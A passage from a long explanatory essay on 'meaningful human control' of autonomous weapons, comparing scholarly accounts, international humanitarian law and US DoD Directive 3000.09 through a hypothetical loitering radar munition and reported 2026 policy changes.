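- Approval (level 3) might be enough if planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- Approval might also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as some deserts and the high seas.

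Level 5 normally fails to provide meaningful human control, except when an operation is so narrowly limited in space and time that people can reliably trace the choice of target to a human. If a commander fires a salvo at a specific line of tanks, for example, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but she has chosen what to attack.

The radar munition fails under these rules because it is an offensive weapon, it loiters, nobody knows its target's position at launch, the truck has a crew, and there are civilians in the area. Adding an abort button or requiring approval of a single match would not be enough, because an operator would have to choose the target.

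Limiting a munition's search to a set area does not make human control over it meaningful either. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" set by its operator. It cannot loiter, so to avoid wasting it, the operator must already believe there are valid targets in the box. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but still advise against an exception. They also report that an earlier version of Brimstone, which could only operate autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

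The most serious practical objection comes from the Modern War Institute, which argues that requiring a positive human action before an attack would deprive armed forces of one of the main benefits of autonomy, that a machine can take over a task people do more slowly. There is also a political difficulty. If exceptions need international agreement, a few states could block them, and the strict default would then apply even to weapons that most states consider safe.

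Amoroso and Tamburrini see some of this slowness as an advantage. If people have to choose targets, attacks happen at a pace people can follow, and opposing autonomous weapons are less likely to set off a conflict nobody intended. They justify the strict default by pointing to uncertainty about how these weapons behave, and they expect military powers to accept it more easily because it allows exceptions.

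This reply is strongest for large numbers of fast weapons that could react to each other, and less convincing for one slow munition whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Under the default, that munition could not attack, and the radar would still threaten the commander's aircraft. Whether that threat is worth accepting depends on how often such a munition would hit something other than the radar, which cannot be determined from the model.

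### Control through the whole targeting process

The accounts so far focus mainly on a weapon and the people who design or operate it. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that this focus is too narrow. She attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners. She describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases that can overlap and repeat.

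Political leaders first set objectives and approve broad sets of targets. In the first phase, the commander turns these into military tasks. In the second, staff analyse possible targets, check them and prioritise them. In the third, they match each target with a suitable means, which may be a weapon or something non-lethal. The later phases lead to carrying out the operation and assessing its results.

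Many people have therefore helped to select the radar munition's target before launch. Political leaders may have approved air defences as a type of target, intelligence staff put this type of radar on a list, and others chose a loitering munition to deal with it. Ekelhof concludes that selecting targets is not just a function of the weapon, and suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of targeting. She wants the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, because software could weaken human control in the intelligence phases even if a person fires every weapon. Software could also strengthen control by helping people understand the situation better.

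Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, drew a more definite conclusion from the same doctrine. He argues that in many situations states may lawfully use weapons that select targets without direct human input, provided they follow steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapon in the conditions at the time. On his argument, the commander could launch the munition if she and her staff had done this work properly.

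Good planning helps little with things that change afterwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this point against the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They accept that this may work for known targets that planners can map in advance. But a loitering munition searches for targets that appear later, and the state still has a duty to protect civilians even when it can no longer influence what the weapon does.

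Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven criticize Roorda for a different reason. They agree that control does not require a person at the moment of attack, but they doubt that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. An official procedure can require a general to consider all this without giving her the ability to do so.

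Ekelhof warns that autonomous technology could lead to an unacceptable loss of control, and she does not claim that the process guarantees it. She quotes US Air Force doctrine on how people absorbed in daily details can slip into "blind target servicing". Her account is therefore more useful for finding where people exercise control than for determining how much is enough. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) tries to connect the two approaches by combining control through military planning with control through design.

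### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the word "control". They understand meaningful human control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that such control defeats the purpose of autonomy, breaks down when the enemy disrupts communications, and makes decisions too slow.

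Hepworth and colleagues instead propose extending "mission command" to machines. Many Western armed forces say they follow this approach, in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, then lets her subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who wanted people to set well-defined limits on a machine's actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions about their future medical care.

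Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation in which an autonomous ground vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of the three routes it offers and tells it to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without her approval, which she gives afterwards. They present the detour as the kind of initiative that a commander would expect from a human team.

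A commander could give the radar munition a mission of this type, bounded by the box, the time limit and the acceptable risk. It would probably pass if developers had shown in advance that it would stay within those bounds. But the evacuation is an awkward model for an attack. The vehicle's detour mainly affected the soldier it was carrying, whereas a munition that followed the radar truck 500 metres out of the box after the link failed would put people at risk in an area that nobody had checked.

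A deeper problem is that mission command depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge does not apply to machines in the same way. Unlike a lieutenant who misuses her initiative, a munition cannot face a court martial. They answer that a commander can have justified confidence in a machine after training and certification, and that human decisions always precede its use. They want accountability to rest on the controls and norms of the whole military unit.

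State compensation is probably not enough when the harm would be a war crime if a person had caused it. In response to proposals that the state pay for all such damage, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that collective liability cannot replace the criminal responsibility of individuals. Punishing a person condemns the act in a way that compensation does not.

The proposal's criticism may also apply only to a narrow version of control. Heather Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, points out that the earliest version of meaningful human control did not require physical control over a weapon. She understands control as all the structures people create to manage war, including doctrine and procedures. If she is right, much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command was already part of the idea.

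### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

These disagreements support the most common complaint about the phrase, that it has no settled meaning. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appears to solve the problem. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) states that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and concludes that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Liu and Xu note that the United States criticises the concept as subjective and ambiguous, and that its unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in legislation.

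The main defence of the vague phrase "meaningful human control" is that its vagueness kept the negotiations going. States had been unable to agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins. In *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the phrase let diplomats avoid this question and discuss which types and levels of human control are needed over weapons. The law also uses other open terms, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality, and states still regard that rule as binding.

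This defence works for the start of a negotiation, but less well for a treaty. People who disagree about what is excessive at least agree that they are weighing civilian harm against military advantage, whereas those who disagree about what is meaningful may not even agree on whether to examine the operator, the weapon or the planning. So two states could sign the same sentence, and one could launch the radar munition while the other banned it.

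Changing the adjective does not remove the difficulty. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which acknowledges that the answer varies but does not say which context requires what. Negotiators could find out how much they really agree by giving their verdicts on specific cases. For the radar munition, the accounts give these:

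| Account | Does the munition pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's levels | It ranks lowest, at level 5 | Nobody chooses, approves or can veto the target after launch |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably, if the road is quiet | The commander makes an informed decision about a tested weapon, but her reports must be good enough to judge the attack lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, for a commander who wants to spare civilians | The munition cannot respond to the bus or to a ceasefire, even if the commander understands the weapon and her responsibility |
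| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | It loiters and attacks a crewed vehicle in an area with civilians, so a human must choose the target |
| Ekelhof | It depends on the targeting process | People may have exercised control in earlier phases, but the account sets no threshold |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Probably, if it reliably keeps to its limits | The commander sets the purpose, bounds and acceptable risk, and delegates the rest |

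## Does the law of war already require human control?

No treaty in force uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Some writers have nevertheless concluded that the requirement already binds every state as customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. According to *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016), they base this on the many states that support the idea and the near absence of states that oppose it. But the supporting states disagree so widely about what it requires that a custom based on their support would hardly constrain any of them.

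The general rules on attacks are a firmer basis for requiring human control. Additional Protocol I sets them out mainly in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57, and their core also binds states outside the protocol, such as the United States, as customary law. The rules require people to make certain judgements before an attack, but lawyers disagree about whether the rules also require people to keep control of the weapon afterwards.

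### What people must judge

Under the rule of distinction, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Someone therefore has to judge what part the object plays in the fighting. A gunner can make this judgement about a particular building, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make it in advance, about anything that might trigger the weapon.

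How difficult this is depends on the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from civilian objects that become targets through their use. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying there, but may not be one a week later. A military radar's status changes much less, so it is a comparatively suitable target for the radar munition. Even so, the commander must know what else could trigger the munition. In the ICRC's view, launching it without knowing this would be an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51 forbids.

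This judgement is much harder to make in advance about people. A soldier who moves his arms may be surrendering or raising a rifle. States disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as a sign of surrender, and Canada and the United States as a request to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

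Proportionality requires whoever plans or launches an attack to estimate the civilian harm, including indirect harm such as the effects of damaging a city's power supply, and compare it with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule concerns what the attacker expects, so an attack's legality does not depend on how many civilians it actually kills. Because a public road crosses the munition's box, the commander can foresee that a bus might be near the truck and must take this into account. If the bus had driven across fields that nobody ever uses, its passengers' deaths would not make her decision unlawful.

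The rule of precautions contains the clearest reference to human beings. Article 57 places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do whatever is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances.

Article 57 also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty continues after launch, but the clause does not specify who must carry it out. A lawyer could argue that a munition able to recognise buses and turn away would satisfy it. The ICRC replies that such features do not fulfil the duty by themselves. It adds that if a commander could feasibly have used a weapon she could recall, she cannot excuse a failure to protect civilians by saying that the one she used could not be recalled. So the law may oblige her to use a munition with a working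 video link if she has one, but may not if the enemy is jamming every link.

### What counts as one attack?

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This does not settle whether fifty munitions released over a province make one attack or fifty, which is the problem that worried Roff and Moyes. It also does not settle whether an attack begins when a person launches the weapon or when the weapon finds a target.

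The ICRC proposes that each time a weapon selects and engages an object counts as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and that activation is their last chance to do so. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when someone lays a mine.

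On this view, a commander who releases fifty munitions has to be satisfied at launch that every strike they could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while they are active, would be lawful. She can be satisfied of that only if the area is small, the time is short and few kinds of object can trigger the munitions.

Suppose that something relevant changes around the radar truck at random moments, once every ten hours on average. The chance that nothing has changed *t* hours after the last report is then e^(−t/10). The commander's reports were three hours old at launch, so a strike at the end of the two-hour search would rely on five-hour-old information, which has about a 61% chance of still being accurate. At the end of a nine-hour search, the information would be twelve hours old and the chance would be about 30%. The commander's single decision is therefore much less likely to fit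 the circumstances of the strike when the search is longer. A wider box has a similar effect, because her decision then has to cover more roads and villages.

If the whole operation counted as one attack, the commander could weigh the total harm she expects against the total advantage, and the advantage from other strikes might offset one very harmful strike. Eleven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, hold that commanders must assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC partly accepts this. If loitering weapons destroy radars to clear the way for a larger air raid, destroying each radar brings more military advantage than it would alone. But the ICRC insists that the wider attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that each strike must still be proportionate.

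The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently. Under its own definition, an attack on a truck can begin before anyone knows where the truck is. This may seem strange, but if the attack began only when the munition detected a match, the rules on attacks would first apply when nobody could follow them. The ICRC's definition avoids this problem, though it won't persuade someone who thinks the law allows a machine to carry out the final check.

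### The law binds people

The ICRC argues that the law of war already implies human control because it binds people. States and armed groups can act only through human beings, so people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for their answer. Software can perform technical tasks, such as comparing a signal with a profile, but a person has to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the software is good enough for the task. In 2019, the UN expert group agreed by consensus that human judgement is "essential" to ensuring that the use of these weapons complies with the law.

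However, this reading does not produce every limit the ICRC wants. Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to adopt new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would also limit the area, duration and number of their strikes. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

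The radar munition would fail because of the public road. It might satisfy the rule on supervision if a radio link were not feasible and the munition destroyed itself after two hours.

The ICRC thinks rigorous reviews under existing law should already produce many of these limits, but it also wants rules that go further. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to include the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objects in a draft UN report, so that the text would not "merely restate" the law of war.

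### The law regulates effects

According to the opposing view, the law limits the effects and risks of attacks and lets armed forces decide how to stay within those limits. None of the articles mentions an operator, a veto or a video link. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. In an earlier paper that Crootof cites, he held that military necessity and humanity are not separate legal tests, because the rules on attacks already balance them. If he is right, the general idea of humanity does not create a duty of human control.

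The United States has leaned towards this view. According to an account cited by Crootof, an American delegate at the 2014 UN meeting implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, since they are responsible for the programming. A report on the 2015 meeting recorded the objection that meaningful human control might be a useful policy while the technology has shortcomings, but making it a legal criterion could introduce ambiguity and undermine existing targeting law. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, published by the European Society of International Law, raises the question of whether people can decide to use lethal force in advance, through programming.

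An advantage of this view is that it judges a weapon by how well it protects civilians. If an unsupervised munition harmed fewer civilians than a supervised one, it would be odd for a body of law meant to protect them to forbid it for lack of supervision. But the law regulates more than effects, because its rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what a person expected and did. So even someone who rejects any fixed form of control has to accept that a human must make an informed judgement before launch.

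The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. The articles support both the ICRC's claim that a person must judge the attack and the American point that this requires no particular form of supervision. The remaining dispute is over how broad a single judgement can be before it is too vague to count.

### Control as a new rule

Campaigners want a treaty to settle this dispute rather than leaving it to each state's lawyers. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that states should make human control a legal requirement in its own right. It noted that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control, and that other areas of law treat control as a condition for liability or as part of a duty to prevent harm. These precedents show that lawyers can work with the concept, but not that it already applies to every weapon. Human Rights Watch (2020) therefore proposed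 a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without it.

Crootof also regards control as a possible addition to the law, but she is less troubled by its vagueness. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. For example, they accepted that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. Existing limits on new weapons, such as the ban on those that are indiscriminate by nature, are also imprecise, which lets them cover technologies nobody had foreseen.

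Her "floor" limits how states can interpret meaningful human control, but does not set a minimum amount of supervision. States may read the phrase in many ways, as long as no reading conflicts with distinction, proportionality or precautions, or weakens the protection these already give. A government could not, for example, justify a strike expected to cause excessive civilian harm on the grounds that an officer approved it. The floor could also count against a strict requirement of human approval if waiting for approval made civilian deaths more likely. Crootof gives the example of cyber defence, where attacks happen so fast that requiring a person to approve every response would be dangerous.

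The floor would not settle whether the commander may launch the radar munition. It prevents the new principle from making the law worse, but states would still have to agree on what the principle adds.

### A missile launcher in a city

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for UNIDIR, contains fictional military situations that officials can use to test their legal views. The scenarios include facts and questions, and users draw the legal conclusions themselves.

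In one scenario, the states of Alpha and Beta are at war, and Alpha is losing aircraft to a small mobile missile launcher with its own radar. The launcher is hidden in Beta Prime, one of Beta's most crowded cities. It moves between narrow streets, transmits only briefly and imitates civilian communication signals. If Alpha waits to identify the launcher more clearly, it may move deeper into the city.

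Alpha could send an autonomous weapon to strike the launcher while it is stationary and transmitting, or while it moves between firing positions. In the favourable scenario, heat, radar and signals data all place the launcher within the same block, and few people are nearby. In the adverse scenario, civilian equipment on the rooftops transmits on overlapping frequencies, and the launcher is among homes and shops.

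As in the loitering munition case, the launcher and radar are military by nature, so the main difficulties are finding the right object and judging what is around it. In the adverse version, the commander could not be confident that the weapon would ignore a rooftop antenna. The ICRC's reading would forbid the launch, and an assessment based on effects probably would too, because the expected errors and civilian harm would be high. In the favourable version, both approaches might allow a strike confined to one block and a few minutes, although the ICRC's proposed treaty would still prohibit it if civilians were present.

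The readings are more likely to diverge if the weapon has an excellent test record but must search several blocks that nobody can observe. Someone who looks at effects could rely on the weapon's expected error rate. One of the general questions Persi Paoli and colleagues provide is whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one. The ICRC would ask whether the commander could assess every strike the weapon might make there, which a low average error rate cannot establish.

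Another scenario, about troops massing near villages, includes the question of how far the law requires a human operator to assess proportionality, "if at all". Persi Paoli and colleagues also report an earlier UNIDIR finding that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disputes over how to interpret the law of war. A new treaty on these weapons might therefore leave some of these disagreements unresolved unless it also defined terms such as "attack".

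### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC considers these reviews important for every state, because a state that has not examined its weapons can hardly be sure that its forces are able to fight lawfully. The article does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders may be unable to check the reasoning.

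Reviewers assess a type of weapon in its normal or expected use. They might approve the radar munition for two-hour searches over open country and reject it for use over towns. They could not approve a particular launch, because they would not know what was in the search area that day. The commander therefore still has their own duties after a favourable review.

To reach a conclusion, the reviewers must be able to predict what the weapon will do. For the munition, they need to know how its sensors work, what its target profile contains, and how it responds to bad weather, decoys and false signals. According to the ICRC, using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind.

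Suppose the munition passes its review in spring. In June, engineers retrain its software on recordings from the front, and it now recognises more military radars but sometimes also reacts to a weather radar. The spring tests did not cover this version. The ICRC holds that a state must conduct a new review whenever a modification alters a weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. If the enemy changes its signals every week, an armed force may want to update the software faster than reviewers can test it. The force could reduce the burden of review by defining in advance which changes are minor, but a small change to machine-learning software may have effects that are hard to foresee.

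A weapon that continues to learn after launch is a more serious problem, because reviewers cannot test in advance the version that will carry out the attack. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any circumstances. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose combined behaviour users can predict only as probabilities. Gunners also rely on probabilities when they fire a shell, but they know from repeated tests how far shells tend to stray, whereas a system that keeps changing may not have a stable error rate to measure. The objection does not apply to software that learns before the review and stays fixed afterwards, because reviewers can at least test what the armed force will use, even if they cannot fully explain how it works.

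### Who is legally responsible?

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I can oblige it to pay compensation for violations. Autonomy changes little here, because soldiers launched the munition. But compensation requires a violation, and the deaths on the bus may not be one if the commander took every feasible precaution and reasonably expected no excessive harm.

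Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack that kills civilians is a grave breach, the most serious kind of violation, only if someone commits it wilfully. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes negligence. A court could therefore convict a commander who attacked a road knowing it was full of refugees, or who knowingly ignored a serious defect in a munition. It probably could not convict a commander who carelessly failed to read the munition's test report, or an engineer who made an honest mistake.

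Command responsibility does not easily fill this gap. Under Articles 86 and 87, a superior can be responsible for failing to take feasible steps to prevent a subordinate's breach if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that the subordinate was going to commit it. This covers a commander who lets a lieutenant launch the munition unlawfully, but not a case where the only "subordinate" is the munition, which cannot commit a crime. In *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report that Crootof cites, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic warned of a lack of accountability for such weapons.

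Unlike the moral gap that Sparrow described, the legal gap does not depend on whether a machine makes real choices. It already exists for ordinary weapons, since carelessness with artillery may not be a war crime either. Autonomous weapons could widen it by increasing the number of strikes in which nobody knew enough to act wilfully. A clear duty to assess all possible strikes before launch would narrow it somewhat, because investigators could then ask what the commander knew about the box and why she thought it was safe.

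Investigators would also need evidence from the weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how a system documents the way it identifies and prioritises targets, so that a state can investigate alleged violations. If a loitering munition does not transmit its sensor data before it strikes, investigators may be able to reconstruct the decision to launch it but not why it dived at a particular truck.

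## What do national military rules require?

The law of war leaves states to work out how their commanders should judge an attack, and how far they must be able to correct that judgement later. Some governments have written rules on this for their own armed forces. These rules are policy, so governments can change them without a vote or a treaty, but officers and engineers work from them, and some are quite specific.

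The most detailed public example is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which had been amended once, in 2017. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, called the new text "a clarification, not a major change".

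### The duty to allow human judgement

The directive's central requirement is that weapon designers and developers build autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that allow both commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate these weapons must use them with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

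The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the 2023 version again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, the United States said it had chosen the flexible word "appropriate" because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

The directive does not use the phrase "human control". It uses "operator control" only in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator must keep control over which targets it engages. The difference between judgment and control matters because a commander can finish judging an attack before launch, whereas control suggests that she can still influence it afterwards.

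Some of the Department of Defense's requirements resemble what campaigners call control. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Later changes require further tests to ensure that critical safety features still work. The directive allows for some error, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's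 objectives.

These duties depend on people to carry them out. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds.

### Who must approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

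The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against very fast or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some forms of electronic attack do

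None of the exemptions covers autonomous weapons that select people as targets. The directive always requires senior review of these weapons but does not prohibit them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the duties to design for human judgement, to conduct testing, or to carry out a separate legal review.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who had earlier written with Scharre on meaningful human control, directed the Pentagon office handling this policy by 2023. He told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Excluding non-weapons has wider effects, because it leaves out decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain from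 finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system.

The directive doesn't require the department to publish the results of a review. In September 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. According to Breaking Defense, a military news site, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Without published decisions, outsiders can't tell whether the services had avoided building weapons that required review or had classified what they built as exempt.

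### The radar munition under American review

If the US Army wanted to buy the radar munition, officials would first have to decide whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The manufacturer might argue that it is semi-autonomous because the commander selects the target by loading the profile of one type of radar vehicle.

The 2023 directive rules this argument out. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select either individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group. The commander has chosen only a type and the munition finds the truck, so the munition is autonomous. It needs both approvals because no exemption covers an explosive weapon that attacks without supervision and does not defend anything locally.

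The answer could be different if scouts had located a particular truck and the munition flew straight there, then switched on its seeker. The Department of Defense treats homing weapons as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker finds only the selected targets. So an almost identical munition could need approval from three senior officials or none, depending on its intended use. If the army also meant to search the box with it, the munition would need the review.

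Before development, the reviewers would check that the design allows appropriate human judgement in the planning and use of the weapon. Under this wording, they can count the commander's choice of the box and the time limit as human judgement. They would also check that the munition stays within those limits, that its design and planned use account for risks to things other than the target, such as the bus, and that it has a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

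Before fielding, they would need evidence from tests, including tests against likely enemy countermeasures such as decoys. They would also check that crews are adequately trained, that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, and that lawyers have completed their review.

The munition's lack of a radio link would probably be the most difficult issue. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Without a link, nobody can do this while the munition is in flight. If its signal matching counts as AI, the reviewers would have to decide whether self-destruction after two hours is enough. The principle does not apply if the matching counts as ordinary software, so a simpler munition would have one fewer requirement to meet.

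The munition could plausibly pass review for use over open country, though the commander would remain responsible for each launch. If engineers later retrained the software, the munition would not need new senior approval unless the change was too substantial for the earlier approval to cover. The department itself decides whether it is.

### Does the directive permit more than people think?

The directive gained an early reputation as a restraint. Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and arms control advocate, disagreed in *US Killer Robot Policy: Full Speed Ahead* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2013). He argued that the policy overrode resistance within the armed forces and signalled to manufacturers that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons.

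Gubrud argued that requiring approval does not ban any weapon, since the officials who conduct the review can approve any weapon they consider to meet its criteria. He also objected to the treatment of semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and decide when to fire, all without senior review, provided that an operator has selected the targets. He thought this condition too weak because engineers could develop nearly everything a fully autonomous weapon needs under the semi-autonomous label, leaving only a small step to full autonomy. He later pointed to the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can use its own sensors to find a ship among others. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous because people choose the target before launch.

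The Pentagon accepts the first part of this description but not the criticism. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the directive is meant to ensure that the department can develop and field any autonomous weapons it needs safely, responsibly and lawfully. Horowitz emphasised to Breaking Defense (2023) that senior officials still make the final decision on each system. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) annotates the revised text; Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original. On this view, the directive was never meant to be a ban, and a demanding review can reject bad weapons while still allowing good ones.

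Gubrud is right about what the text permits. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports a similar reading by experts ten years later. His second point is now somewhat weaker because the 2023 glossary defines a "specific target group", which the 2012 glossary did not. A manufacturer can no longer call a munition semi-autonomous just because someone chose the type of vehicle it seeks. But an operator can still select a formation of tanks and leave most of the remaining work to the weapon. Outsiders cannot judge whether the review is demanding in practice.

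### What changed in 2026

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said in a January 2026 memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang writes that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, but it did not rewrite the directive, which, as of that summer, had last been updated in January 2023.

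In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that predicts a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance goes further than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop.

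President Trump then ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

The memorandum gives conflicting signals about what the update should contain. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition to each weapon in flight, the radar munition would need a radio link. If the Pentagon applied the definition to the programme as a whole, engineers could take corrective action between launches.

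In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would go further by writing the review into law. According to Liang, the bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, include methods for intervening in or ending an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The radar munition would have difficulty meeting the first two requirements. The committee also wanted to forbid any use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

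In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey that gives some evidence of how closely officials follow existing guidance. It covered officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the gaps concern the monitoring and expertise that the directive relies on.

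Hegseth told staff to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Many of these weapons could qualify for the exemptions for supervised defence. They would then get no senior review, so the legal review would matter more.

### Britain

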